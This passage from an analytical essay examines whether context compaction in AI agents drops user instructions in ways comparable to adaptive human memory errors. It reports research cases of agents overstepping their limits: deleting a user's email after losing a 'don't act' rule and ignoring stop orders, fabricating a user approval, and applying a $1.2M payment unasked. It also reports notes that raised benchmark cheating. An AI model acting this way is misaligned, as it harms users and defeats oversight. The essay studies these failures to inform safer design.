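In this formula, *m* is the summary, *h* is the context before compaction, *h̃* is the shorter context that contains the summary, and *s* is the text added since the compaction. π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The sum covers every token of the agent's actions until the next compaction or the end of the run, and E is the average over the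 ways the agent might continue.

The distortion is the total difference between what the agent is inclined to do given the summary and what it would be inclined to do given the full history.

Partway through the web shop task, the user mentioned that Swiss invoices round to five centimes. Suppose an agent with the full history would round correctly with a probability of 90%, but an agent with a summary that omits the rule would do so with a probability of only 10%. If we treat the rounding as a single choice, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76. If the summary had kept the rule and the probability were 85%, the divergence would be about 0.01. Omitting an old log that doesn't affect the agent's next actions would add nothing to the divergence.

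Jiang and colleagues train the model to maximize task success minus weighted distortion. They use the distortion both to give more credit to summaries that change the agent's behaviour less and to train the agent, when it has only the summary, to act as it would have with the full history.

In tests on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a window of 32,000 tokens, the method improved on training for task success alone. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 62.8% on difficult search questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

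The signal for summaries did little by itself. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the search questions and raised it by 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified. The full gains appeared only when Jiang and colleagues also trained the agent's later actions. The result on SWE-bench Verified also depended on the signal's weight, and with two of the four weights they tried, the model did slightly worse than with task success alone. Summary length again showed no consistent change. With the full method, the average summary was shorter for search questions (709 tokens instead of 1,146) and slightly longer for software tasks (1,003 instead of 966).

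The method addresses part of the credit problem. Both sides of the comparison use the same model and the same later text, so any difference in behaviour must come from replacing the history with the summary. But the method can't separate the omissions within a summary, because every token in the summary receives the same distortion score. An omission that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour is penalised along with one that does.

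The comparison also misses some losses. When the agent compacts its history a second time, the "full" history already contains the first summary in place of the original events. If the first summary dropped the Swiss rounding rule and the agent needs it only after the second compaction, the loss never counts against the summary that caused it. Jiang and colleagues keep the original task description word for word, which protects the instructions in it but not any that a user adds later.

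*RECAP* poses a deeper problem for the adaptive argument because it penalizes any departure from how the agent would act with the full history, which it treats as distortion. Suppose the history contains a mistaken diagnosis that the agent keeps returning to. Leaving it out of the summary might help the agent find the real fault, but the distortion would be high because the agent would behave differently. The reward for success may outweigh this penalty, but the distortion signal still discourages the omissions that would best support the adaptive argument.

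The full history was a sensible standard in these experiments. Before training, the model answered 49.2% of the search questions with a window of 128,000 tokens and no compaction, but 40.7% with compaction at 32,000 tokens. The full history may be a worse standard elsewhere, since Li and colleagues' trained model did better with compaction than with a longer window.

If an omission doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the distortion signal doesn't select against it. Being harmless doesn't give the omission a function, just as it doesn't give one to the sound of a heartbeat.

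### How training resembles natural selection

The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a process a "stabilizing process" when the past effects of a behaviour help explain why it persists. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes the three kinds he recognizes: natural selection, a behaviour helping an individual survive, and learning from feedback. Cao draws a direct analogy between such processes and the "loss landscape" of machine learning, a surface on which training moves a model downhill towards fewer errors.

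Learning is more selective than survival. If finding food keeps a bird alive, everything else the bird does becomes more likely to continue too, including its useless habits. By contrast, a monkey that gets juice when it reaches to the left becomes more likely to reach left, but not to scratch its ear.

After a single successful run, a reward shared by the whole run works like survival, because it makes everything the agent wrote more likely. Over many runs it works more like learning, but only to the extent that the agent's choices vary independently of one another.

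Shea also requires that a behaviour's contribution be systematic and direct. When a monkey picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps picking up grapes, but only getting the grape explains this directly, so getting the grape is the function. By this standard, an omission that only accompanies a helpful omission has no function, even if training makes it common.

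Training can be compared with natural selection in how variants arise, how successful ones last and how they are passed on. Variants arise because a model's output is partly random. Jiang and colleagues have the agent attempt each task eight times in a training step, and its summaries can differ each time. But the model mostly produces variants that were already probable. If it drops a certain kind of instruction from 99 summaries in 100, only one in 100 shows the effect of keeping it. If it never keeps the instruction, training cannot reinforce keeping it.

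Retention is less like reproduction, because the program discards the summaries after training on them and only the model's probabilities change. This need not matter on Garson's account, since selection requires only that alternatives compete for a common resource, and probability arguably counts as such a resource.

Every later run inherits the effects of training through the weights. If the weights encode the functions that a model was selected to perform, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, they also preserve whatever came along with those functions, such as the tendency of Li and colleagues' exempt summaries to get shorter.

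A harmful gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on a chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking. Similarly, if the same weights make a summary brief and make it omit rules, training that favors brevity can also favor the omission. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so the harmful gene and the useful one can separate over generations, but training doesn't reshuffle a model's weights this way. Only runs in which the model is brief and still keeps the rules can help training separate the two.

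### Which functions a trained summarizer has

On Garson's account, training on task success can give a summarizer functions. A model like Composer also passes the stricter Play-Doh test of Grzankowski and colleagues, because its developers have changed the model itself to make it better at summarizing.

The best-supported function is keeping the details an agent needs to continue. When Li and colleagues used the reward to train summarization, the summaries became more detailed and the agents solved more tasks. An omission has a selected-effects function only if summaries with the omission led to success more often than similar summaries without it, and training made the omission more common for that reason. None of these studies made that comparison.

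In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents with longer summaries compacted their histories less often than those with exempt summaries, even though a shorter summary plausibly helps an agent by leaving it more room to work before the next compaction. Li and colleagues think the agents with longer summaries compacted less often because they repeated less work.

The intention account gives a similar result. Li and colleagues intended their summarizer to help the agent complete its task, and their experiments give good reason to believe that it can, as Houkes and Vermaas require. But they largely let training determine which details to drop. Even if they intended the summarizer to drop whatever the agent would not need, that intention does not cover an omission that hurts the agent or merely accompanies a useful one.

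On Cummins's account, an omission needs only to help explain something the agent can do to have a function. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) uses a procedure that could test this. It keeps the agent, its tools and its settings fixed and inserts different versions of the context at the same point, so any systematic difference in later behaviour comes from the context. A researcher could restore a single missing item and see whether the agent does better or worse. If the agent did worse with the item restored, the omission would have a causal-role function, even if training had never favoured it.

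## Do the costs that shape a summarizer match the harm its losses do?

Training a summarizer on task success can favour omissions that help the agent finish its task. The fourth premise of the adaptive argument requires that the harm from lost information also shaped what the summarizer loses, but a loss can harm the user without making the agent fail.

Evolutionary psychologists have worked out what kinds of error to expect from a system shaped by the consequences of its errors. Their theory offers a way to check whether a summarizer's losses are errors of that kind.

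### Erring on the cheaper side

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out error management theory. A judgement made under uncertainty can produce a false alarm, such as mistaking a stick for a snake, or a miss, such as mistaking a snake for a stick. If one of these errors has been more harmful throughout a species' history, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one, even if the bias leads to more errors in total.

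Suppose an animal sees a long, thin shape in the grass. If correct judgements cost nothing, it does best to treat the shape as a snake when

*p*(*e* | *s*) / *p*(*e* | ¬*s*) > [*p*(¬*s*) / *p*(*s*)] × [*C*ₐ / *C*ₘ]

Here *e* is what the animal sees, *s* means the shape is a snake, and ¬*s* means it is a stick. *C*ₐ is the cost of a false alarm, and *C*ₘ is the cost of a miss. The left-hand side measures how much better the evidence fits a snake than a stick.

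Haselton and Nettle assume that there are nine sticks for every snake. If fleeing a stick and missing a snake each cost 1 unit, the animal should move away only when what it sees is more than nine times as likely to come from a snake as from a stick. If missing a snake costs 50 units instead, that threshold falls to 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, and the animal should move away even from a shape that fits a stick five times better than a snake. It should move whenever the chance of a snake is above about 2%. Engineers design smoke detectors on the same principle and accept many false alarms to avoid missing a fire.

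Human perception has biases of this kind. People judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. Johnson and colleagues (2013) describe such biases as "a general feature of life".

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, object that caution does not require a false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure no car is coming, since it is enough to believe that one might be. McKay and Efferson also distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. In their view, error management theory makes a new claim about belief only if something prevents people from forming accurate estimates of probability.

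The objection matters for summaries because a summarizer can also be cautious without distorting anything. The web shop summary could have kept the agent's doubt about the folder and its plan to ask first. Leaving them out made the more harmful error more likely.

McKay and Dennett also say that an artifact would misinform people adaptively only if its makers designed it to misinform and the misinformation benefited the person who received it. They know of no clear case. The closest is the car mirror that makes other cars look further away than they are, but the distortion is only a by-product of a wider field of view, and a printed warning reduces the danger. A summary likewise gives a wide view of a long history but distorts it somewhat, and it usually carries no warning about what it left out.

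### A file path and a prohibition

Suppose the summarizer in the web shop example has room for one more line. It can record either that the export code is in export.py or that the agent must ask before deleting anything. The expected harm from dropping a line is the chance that the line will matter multiplied by the harm if it is missing. The figures below are invented.

The agent will need the path in 90% of sessions, but it can find the file again with a search that costs 5 cents. The expected loss from dropping the path is 0.9 × $0.05 = $0.045. The rule matters in only 2% of sessions, when it would stop the agent from deleting something the user wants to keep, but each wrong deletion costs her $500. The expected loss from dropping the rule is 0.02 × $500 = $10, more than 200 times as much. Keeping the rule would still be the better choice if a wrong deletion cost only $3.

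By the same reasoning, if each extra line costs 1 cent in tokens, the path is worth including only if the agent has more than a 20% chance of needing it (0.01/0.05). The rule is worth including if the chance is greater than 1 in 50,000 (0.01/500). A summarizer well adapted to the user's costs would therefore keep many prohibitions that never came up.

Suppose developers train the summarizer with a reward of 1 when the agent completes its task and 0 when it fails, and the agent normally succeeds in 60% of runs. When the agent needs the path and the summary lacks it, searching for it uses up some of the agent's limited steps and lowers its chance of success by one percentage point. The agent needs the path in 90% of runs, so dropping it lowers the success rate by 0.9 percentage points.

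The effect of dropping the rule depends on how training handles the agent's questions. If nobody answers them, an agent that stops to ask never finishes. Keeping the rule then makes 2% of runs certain to fail, which lowers the success rate from 60% to 58.8%. Training would therefore favour keeping the path and dropping the rule, which is the opposite of what the user needs.

The developers could fix this by simulating a user who answers questions and adding a test that fails if the folder is gone. Dropping the rule would then lower the success rate by 1.2 points.

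| | Path to the file | Rule about deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the line matters | 90% | 2% |
| Cost to the user if it is missing then | $0.05 | $500 |
| Expected loss to the user | $0.045 | $10 |
| Effect of dropping it on success, if nobody answers questions | −0.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Effect of dropping it on success, with answers and a test for the folder | −0.9 points | −1.2 points |

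The improved training favours keeping both lines, but it gives the rule only about a third more weight than the path, although the rule is over 200 times as important to the user. With a reward of 1 or 0, no mistake can count for more than one failed run, however much damage it does.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that a reward for correct results can still protect some constraints. The tests for a software task check many of its requirements, so an agent that loses a tested requirement may also lose its reward. But tests run on finished code cannot show whether the agent asked before it acted.

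### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She was running the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, on a computer at home, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that the setup had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting her email, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

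Yue came to trust the agent on a small inbox that never filled the context window, so this kind of loss could not occur. A developer who tests a summarizer only on short tasks, or only on tasks without prohibitions, could not see it either.

The lost instruction does not explain everything that went wrong, because the agent also ignored several orders to stop that Yue sent while it was deleting her emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent afterwards told her it would record her request as a permanent rule in a file that survives compaction. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake.

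One incident cannot show how often compaction has this effect, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated it in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the agent an inbox of 460 emails and used Pi, a compaction prompt that OpenClaw uses. A simulated user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until told to. The program compacted the history when it passed 100,000 tokens. After that, the user sent only messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five wordings, which gave 100 sessions.

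The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the number fell to 13. Comparing the sessions with and without the reminder is fairer than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailbox, whereas an agent that has just started has had less opportunity to delete anything.

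The 13 remaining cases show that an agent can break a rule even when it has the rule in view. In one, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that started from a summary without the rule, and in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) whose summary kept it. The 8% is only a rough figure, because those 25 sessions came from five summaries. In the other 47 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, and a developer watching one of them would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

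### Which constraints survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then measured the loss more widely with a test suite called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version). They wrote 15 constraints and inserted them one at a time into the first user message of long histories of chat, tool use and online research. After compacting each history, they had another model judge whether the constraint was still in the result. The model's verdicts matched a human's in all 50 cases they checked.

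On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but this figure includes two methods that do not write summaries and kept almost nothing. The summarizing models alone averaged about 23%, though results varied widely. The table gives the percentage for some of these models.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
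| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

These are small or older models, and stronger ones may keep more. GPT-5.4 mini also worked from longer histories, about 220,000 tokens. Still, the same model with the same prompt can preserve nearly every constraint (the 98% result) or lose nearly all of them (the 6.7% result).

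These summarizers tended to keep preferences best, such as using metric units. They were worst at keeping rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, and in several settings they were no better at keeping rules about actions, such as not sending email. If the harm from breaking constraints had shaped the summarizers, they should be best at keeping the constraints that are most dangerous to break. With only three constraints of each type, some of these differences may be due to wording.

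A constraint's position in the history also strongly affected whether the summary kept it. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how close the constraint is to the instruction to summarize. That closeness is unrelated to how much harm breaking the constraint would cause, and users often state their constraints at the start.

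A summarizer can respond when a user says something matters, which is some sign of sensitivity to the harm a loss would do. When the user introduced a constraint with the words "This is an important constraint", gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt kept 22.0% of the constraints instead of 9.1%. It still lost more than three-quarters of them.

The Pi prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but it requires exact wording only for "file paths, function names, and error messages". An agent can usually recover these, but Salle and colleagues note that many user instructions in real sessions exist nowhere else.

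Keeping the constraints would take little extra time or space, so saving either cannot justify losing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a separate list of constraints, which the program added to the end of each summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints and took an average of at most 13 seconds per history.

In a related test, an agent received requests that could lead it to break one of six constraints. It complied with the constraint 73.4% of the time when it had the full history, 31.8% when it had only the summary, and 99.7% when it had the summary followed by the constraint. Compaction could therefore make agents safer than keeping the full history if summarizers reliably kept the rules. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Missing Boundary* that compaction alone did no harm in simulated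 tasks, but that agents often exceeded their authority when a summary omitted the limits on that authority and a forbidden action was available.

Many lost constraints do little damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Yet a model working with a method that kept fewer than 1% still chose the permitted action out of two 80.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% when it received the constraint again. Many real constraints probably ask for what a competent agent would do anyway. That limits the harm but weakens any pressure on developers to fix the losses.

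### When a note outgrows its occasion

A summary can also keep a permission and drop its limits. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies this in notes that agents write for themselves to use in later sessions. These notes are not compaction summaries, but they pose a similar problem because the agent must act on a short text without the conversation it came from.

They give a minimal example. Suppose that acting without asking is fine in one situation, *c*₀, and harmful in every other. A note can record the condition or lose it:

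*m*_full = (act, *c*₀)  *m*_gist = (act, ·)

The dot means the note doesn't specify a situation. An agent that follows the first note exactly acts without asking only in *c*₀ and does no harm. An agent that follows the second acts without asking everywhere, so its rate of harmful actions is *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the probability that the present situation *x* is not the original one. If one task in ten is the kind the user had in mind, the agent does harm in the other nine, even though the action it remembers was right at the time.

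To test this, Liang and colleagues had agents do minor chores, such as deleting old benchmark results. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent then wrote a note about the user. In one case, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

The agent then faced a task with much higher stakes in a new session, with the note in its context. In one such task, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the payment in all ten attempts without the note, but applied the configuration every time when it had the note.

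A model compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them and rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the instructions. The average increase was about two levels on a five-level scale, which runs from permission for a single action to a general permission that covers irreversible harm to others. Some of the users' replies were easy to read broadly. For example, "You don't need to keep asking me" sounds like it applies to more than a single file.

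Liang and colleagues also gave some agents the full transcript of the original chore instead of a note. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model took the unsafe action without first asking the user, averaged over 100 everyday and 100 coding scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
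| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The transcripts kept the original context but still made every model less safe, so agents overgeneralize when they read a memory as well as when they write one. Notes made four of the models even less safe than transcripts did, so turning the conversation into a note did additional harm. For Opus 4.8, notes and transcripts were equally harmful.

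The missing condition may not be the main reason notes are worse. In one comparison, notes with a fairly narrow scope led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, nearly as often as the broadest notes (86%). Perhaps an agent treats any note about a user's wishes as an instruction for the present task. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that fell outside the original permission, so these rates do not measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

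The effect on Fable 5, the strongest of the five, was small, which suggests that better models may largely avoid this error. But Fable 5 made a similar error after writing notes about users who wanted rigorous criticism, claiming to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. On a benchmark where an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Fable 5's. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the newer ones were more affected on this benchmark.

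These notes err in the wrong direction by the standard of error management. The user loses a few seconds if the agent asks an unnecessary question, but she may lose $1.2 million if it fails to ask a necessary one. An agent adapted to those losses would record a permission as narrower than the user's words suggested, and would sometimes ask when it did not need to.

In an appendix on related work, Liang and colleagues compare their results with human memory. They cite the 2011 paper by Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques, along with two others, for the finding that memory for gist produces false recall of related items. They add that a note can likewise keep a procedure and lose the conditions that limited it. They do not discuss the 2011 paper's main thesis, the by-product claim, so someone could accept everything they take from that paper and still regard the notes' errors as plain defects.

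### Functional for whom?

In the adaptive argument, the person who remembers is the one who benefits. With an agent, it is less obvious whose benefit counts. OpenAI tells developers that compaction "helps you balance quality, cost, and latency". A shorter summary saves the developer money and may help the agent complete its task. The user may also get faster and cheaper service, but the harm falls on her if the summary omits her instructions.

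These interests often coincide. If a summary leaves out an old test log that would only have distracted the agent, everyone gains. They diverge when the summary leaves out the rule about deletion, because the user loses her folder while the developer still pays for fewer tokens and the agent finishes without stopping to ask.

McKay and Dennett give an example of the same conflict of interests. A DVD player sold in North America can't play discs from Europe. This frustrates its owner, but the manufacturer intended it, ostensibly to protect film distributors. McKay and Dennett call the restriction "not a bug but a feature". Gu and colleagues defend forgetting in AI agents in almost the same words, but a limitation that is a feature for a product's makers can still be a nuisance to its users.

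Developers do have reasons to care about harm to users. Customers may leave, and an incident like Yue's brings bad publicity. Yue's incident also led Wang, Zhang and colleagues to build a test that developers can now use. But this pressure depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to a lost instruction. Yue could see her email disappearing, while a user may never find out that an agent dropped a rule about keeping a client's name out of its files.

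An animal that mistakes a snake for a stick gets bitten, and it also wastes effort if it runs away from sticks. Because the same animal suffers from both errors, natural selection can balance one against the other. With a summarizer, the cost of keeping an unnecessary line falls mainly on the developer, while losing a necessary one can harm the user. The best balance for the developer may therefore be a bad one for the user.

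### The mismatch in people

A defender of summarizers can reply that human memory errors also hurt other people. Memory did not evolve for criminal trials, and an eyewitness who misidentifies a stranger can send that person to prison. If memory for gist can still count as useful on the whole, it seems unfair to say that a summarizer can't because its losses sometimes hurt someone else.

McKay and Dennett's work supports this reply. They argue that an immune system that attacks a life-saving heart transplant is still working normally, because it evolved to attack foreign matter and transplants played no part in its history. They also warn against confusing reproductive success with happiness, since natural selection favours a painful trait if it leads to more descendants. So human memory was not necessarily good for the person who had it, even in the conditions in which it evolved.

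In a typical training run, the agent works on a copy of some files, so nobody is harmed if it deletes the wrong folder. Dropping a rule about deletion is the less harmful error there. A summarizer that drops such rules for real users may therefore be well adapted to its training, just as an immune system that attacks a donor's heart is well adapted to a world without transplants.

This shows that a summarizer can have functions even if it sometimes does harm outside the conditions that shaped it. But it does not show that harm to users shaped its losses, which is the fourth premise. The comparison with the immune system suggests the opposite, because doctors protect a transplanted heart by suppressing the immune response rather than relying on the immune system's history.

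Developers choose a summarizer's training tasks and reward and can change both, whereas nobody designed the environment in which human memory evolved or can now add eyewitness testimony to it. Developers can include tasks in which a deletion counts as a failure, or penalize a broken rule more than an unfinished task. Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record which user gave a permission, along with the task and the occasion. Such changes could make a summarizer's errors match the harm they do more closely than human memory errors do.

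The same freedom makes the present losses harder to excuse. McKay and Dennett excuse a limitation in an artifact if the designer intended it and advertised the product accordingly. A program that solves physics problems with Newton's laws will give wrong answers near the speed of light. This is acceptable if its makers say so, but a malfunction if they claim that it can solve every kind of problem. By this standard, a developer could defend a summarizer that loses rules by warning users not to rely on instructions given in conversation. Without such a warning, a user can reasonably expect "ask before deleting anything" to still apply an hour later.

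Changing the reward would not be simple, because someone has to decide how much worse a wrong deletion is than an unnecessary question. That depends on the user and on what is being deleted, such as a scratch folder or a company's accounts. If the penalty is too small, the agent will keep deleting things it shouldn't, but if it is too large, the agent will interrupt people so often that they tell it to stop asking, which is how the notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments began.

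## What corrects errors of memory in people and in agents?

A memory error does little harm if something corrects it before anyone acts on it. The fifth premise of the adaptive argument is that other people and external records limit both human memory errors and a summarizer's losses. People also check their own memories, usually without noticing.

### How people judge where a memory came from

Someone who remembers taking her medication may only have thought about taking it. Psychologists call judging where a memory came from "source monitoring". Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people base these judgements on the memory's qualities, sometimes quickly and sometimes with deliberate thought, and that the judgements can be wrong.

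On this theory, memories have no labels that give their source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio. Memories of real events usually include more detail about how things looked and where they happened, while memories of imagined events include more traces of the effort of imagining them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people occasionally mistake one for the other. Expectations can also mislead them. In a 1981 experiment, people who had waited briefly in an office were likely to remember seeing books there, although it had none.

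Most of these judgements are quick. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, give an example of a slower one: someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People usually check this carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. This provides some of the sensitivity to harm that the fourth premise needs, although it affects how people check their memories and not what they forget.

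Source monitoring also works only on what comes to mind, so it can expose a false memory but can't reveal that a person has forgotten something. Summarizers often leave things out, and even an agent very good at source monitoring would miss those omissions.

An agent starts with one advantage over people, because the program labels each message in its history as coming from the user, the model or a tool. But a summary usually merges all three into one text, and Johnson and Mitchell note that people make more errors when memories from different sources resemble each other. The web shop summary, for example, doesn't mark the line about deleting exports_old as the agent's own idea. A person who half-remembered an order to delete a folder could at least try to recall who gave it.

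### Memory as a way of convincing others

Checking a memory takes effort and often makes no difference to what a person does. Mahr and Csibra (2018), in *Why do we remember?*, argue that people check their memories largely because they have to justify themselves to others. In their view, the function of episodic memory is to support what people tell one another about the past.

They begin by arguing that keeping the reasons for every belief would take far too much storage, and that most of those reasons would never be needed. A person could store the belief that the oven is off and forget how she learned it. But reasons are useful when someone else has doubts. If John and Jenny are out for a walk and Jenny worries that they left the oven on, John will reassure her more by saying "I remember that we turned it off" than "we turned it off", because he is claiming first-hand knowledge and will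 look unreliable if he is wrong. About a quarter of known languages have grammatical markers for how a speaker came to know something.

Listeners gain from being hard to fool, so speakers benefit from checking a memory before they rely on it in public. Mahr and Csibra therefore describe source monitoring as vigilance that people direct at themselves. If they are right, people should check their memories more carefully when they face a sceptical and well-informed audience. Mahr and Csibra know of no study that has tested whether such an audience reduces the distortions caused by retelling an event.

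Their account fits promises especially well. If Susan promises to meet Alan outside the cinema at eight, the promise leaves no physical trace. If she doesn't appear, Alan can hold her to it only by referring to their conversation. A user who tells an agent to ask before deleting anything is in a similar position, but Susan would probably remember the conversation if Alan reminded her, while after compaction the agent has only the user's word that the instruction was given.

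Mahr and Csibra also distinguish remembering a promise from bookkeeping, which records only who owes what. Bookkeeping is enough to keep a promise but not to settle an argument about what the promise covered. Agents' overbroad notes about their users' wishes have the same weakness, because they record a permission without the occasion it was limited to.

In *Why episodic memory may not be for communication*, De Brigard and Gessell (2018) raise three objections to Mahr and Csibra's account. They argue that some acts of imagination involve the attitude that Mahr and Csibra consider unique to remembering, that the account conflicts with neuropsychological evidence, and that simpler evolutionary explanations are more convincing. *Why might animals remember?*, like Schwartz, allows that episodic memory may have several functions, so the two views may be compatible. Mahr and Csibra make no claims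 about the evolutionary history of memory. Their work makes it plausible that conversation gives people a reason to check their memories, but it does not show that conversation shaped those memories.

Having to convince others can also make memory less accurate. In a 2016 study that Mahr and Csibra describe, experimenters secretly altered participants' reports of a crime they had watched. The participants often failed to notice, and their memories changed to fit the altered reports. Mahr and Csibra think people tend to remember events in ways that support what they have already said, because consistency makes them more believable. This would benefit the speaker but could mislead the listener.

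### Other people's memories

People can also rely on others to remember some things for them. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way couples, families and teams divide up what they need to know. One partner may keep track of medical appointments and the other of car repairs. Neither has to know everything, as long as each knows what the other keeps track of.

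Relying on other people to remember things is the closest human parallel to an agent that leaves information in its files. A person can safely forget the date of an appointment if they remember whom to ask. The web shop agent could likewise rely on its files for the export code, but it could not rely on the user for her rules, because nothing in its summary indicated that she had set any.

Talking about the past spreads information that only one person had, according to *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, a 2025 paper. This is useful when the information is true, but false information may lead other people to remember things that never happened, which psychologists call social contagion.

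In *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021) showed six household scenes to 20 younger and 20 older adults. Participants then took turns recalling the contents with a fictitious participant, whose answers the experimenters had written on cards. Some of these answers named objects that were not in the scenes. When the participants later recalled the scenes alone, both age groups reported having seen some of these objects. They were more likely to do this with objects typical of such a scene than with unusual ones.

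A few words on a card were enough to produce the effect in this experiment, though nobody pressured the participants or was in the room pretending to remember. Warnings do not reliably prevent the effect. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* describes experiments in which participants accepted many of a partner's false items even though the experimenter had warned them about social influence just before the test. People are also more likely to accept false information from someone they trust, according to *Socially induced false memories in the absence of misinformation*.

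An accurate, attentive partner often improves a person's memory. However, *Positive and negative effects of collaboration on suggestibility and false memory* reports that a group recalls more correct items on average than one person, but fewer than appear on the combined lists of people who worked alone. So people check one another better if each writes down what they remember before they talk.

### Conversation is old and writing is recent

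Writing is too recent for natural selection to have adapted human memory much to diaries and files. Conversation is far older. If people have challenged one another's stories for long enough, selection may have favoured memories that could survive a challenge, or left in place errors that a companion would usually correct, though this is speculation.

The fifth premise therefore makes two claims about people. The first, that conversation and records correct many memory errors today, is true. The second is about why human memory came to make the errors it does, and only conversation could help explain that. Diaries are a good way people have found to live with an unreliable memory. Mahr and Csibra similarly treat written contracts as a cultural invention for making promises traceable.

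Summarizers differ from human memory because agents had files from the start. Developers can write and train a summarizer for an agent that will always be able to reread its work. Such a summarizer could reasonably leave out whatever the agent can easily find again, provided the agent actually looks it up.

### What agents recover from disk

Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction harms agents on long tasks. They ran several models in the same coding program, OpenCode, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model.

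The first experiment varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on PaperBench when the threshold was low. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold, where it compacted about 28 times per run, and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion.

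They then compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold. The table gives the results on PaperBench, where the differences were clearest.

| Method | What the program does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent's own model summarizes the history | The standard for comparison: 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Pruning | Also replaces older tool results with a placeholder | Little change |
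| Saved history | Also writes the full history to a file and gives its location in the summary | Little change for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24 |
| No old reasoning | Removes the model's older reasoning before summarizing | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; no drop for the others |
| Smaller summarizer | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; little change for Opus 4.6 |

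No other method did better than the ordinary self-summary on any benchmark. The experiment had only two runs per task and setting, so it could have missed small differences, but a large benefit from any other method is unlikely.

Salle and colleagues attribute the two stronger models' result to the design of the benchmarks, which they call "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, the user gives no instructions along the way, and the agent's work is on disk, so an agent that has forgotten what it wrote can open the file. Information that exists only in the context can't be recovered this way, so the result may not show that summaries keep everything an agent needs in other tasks.

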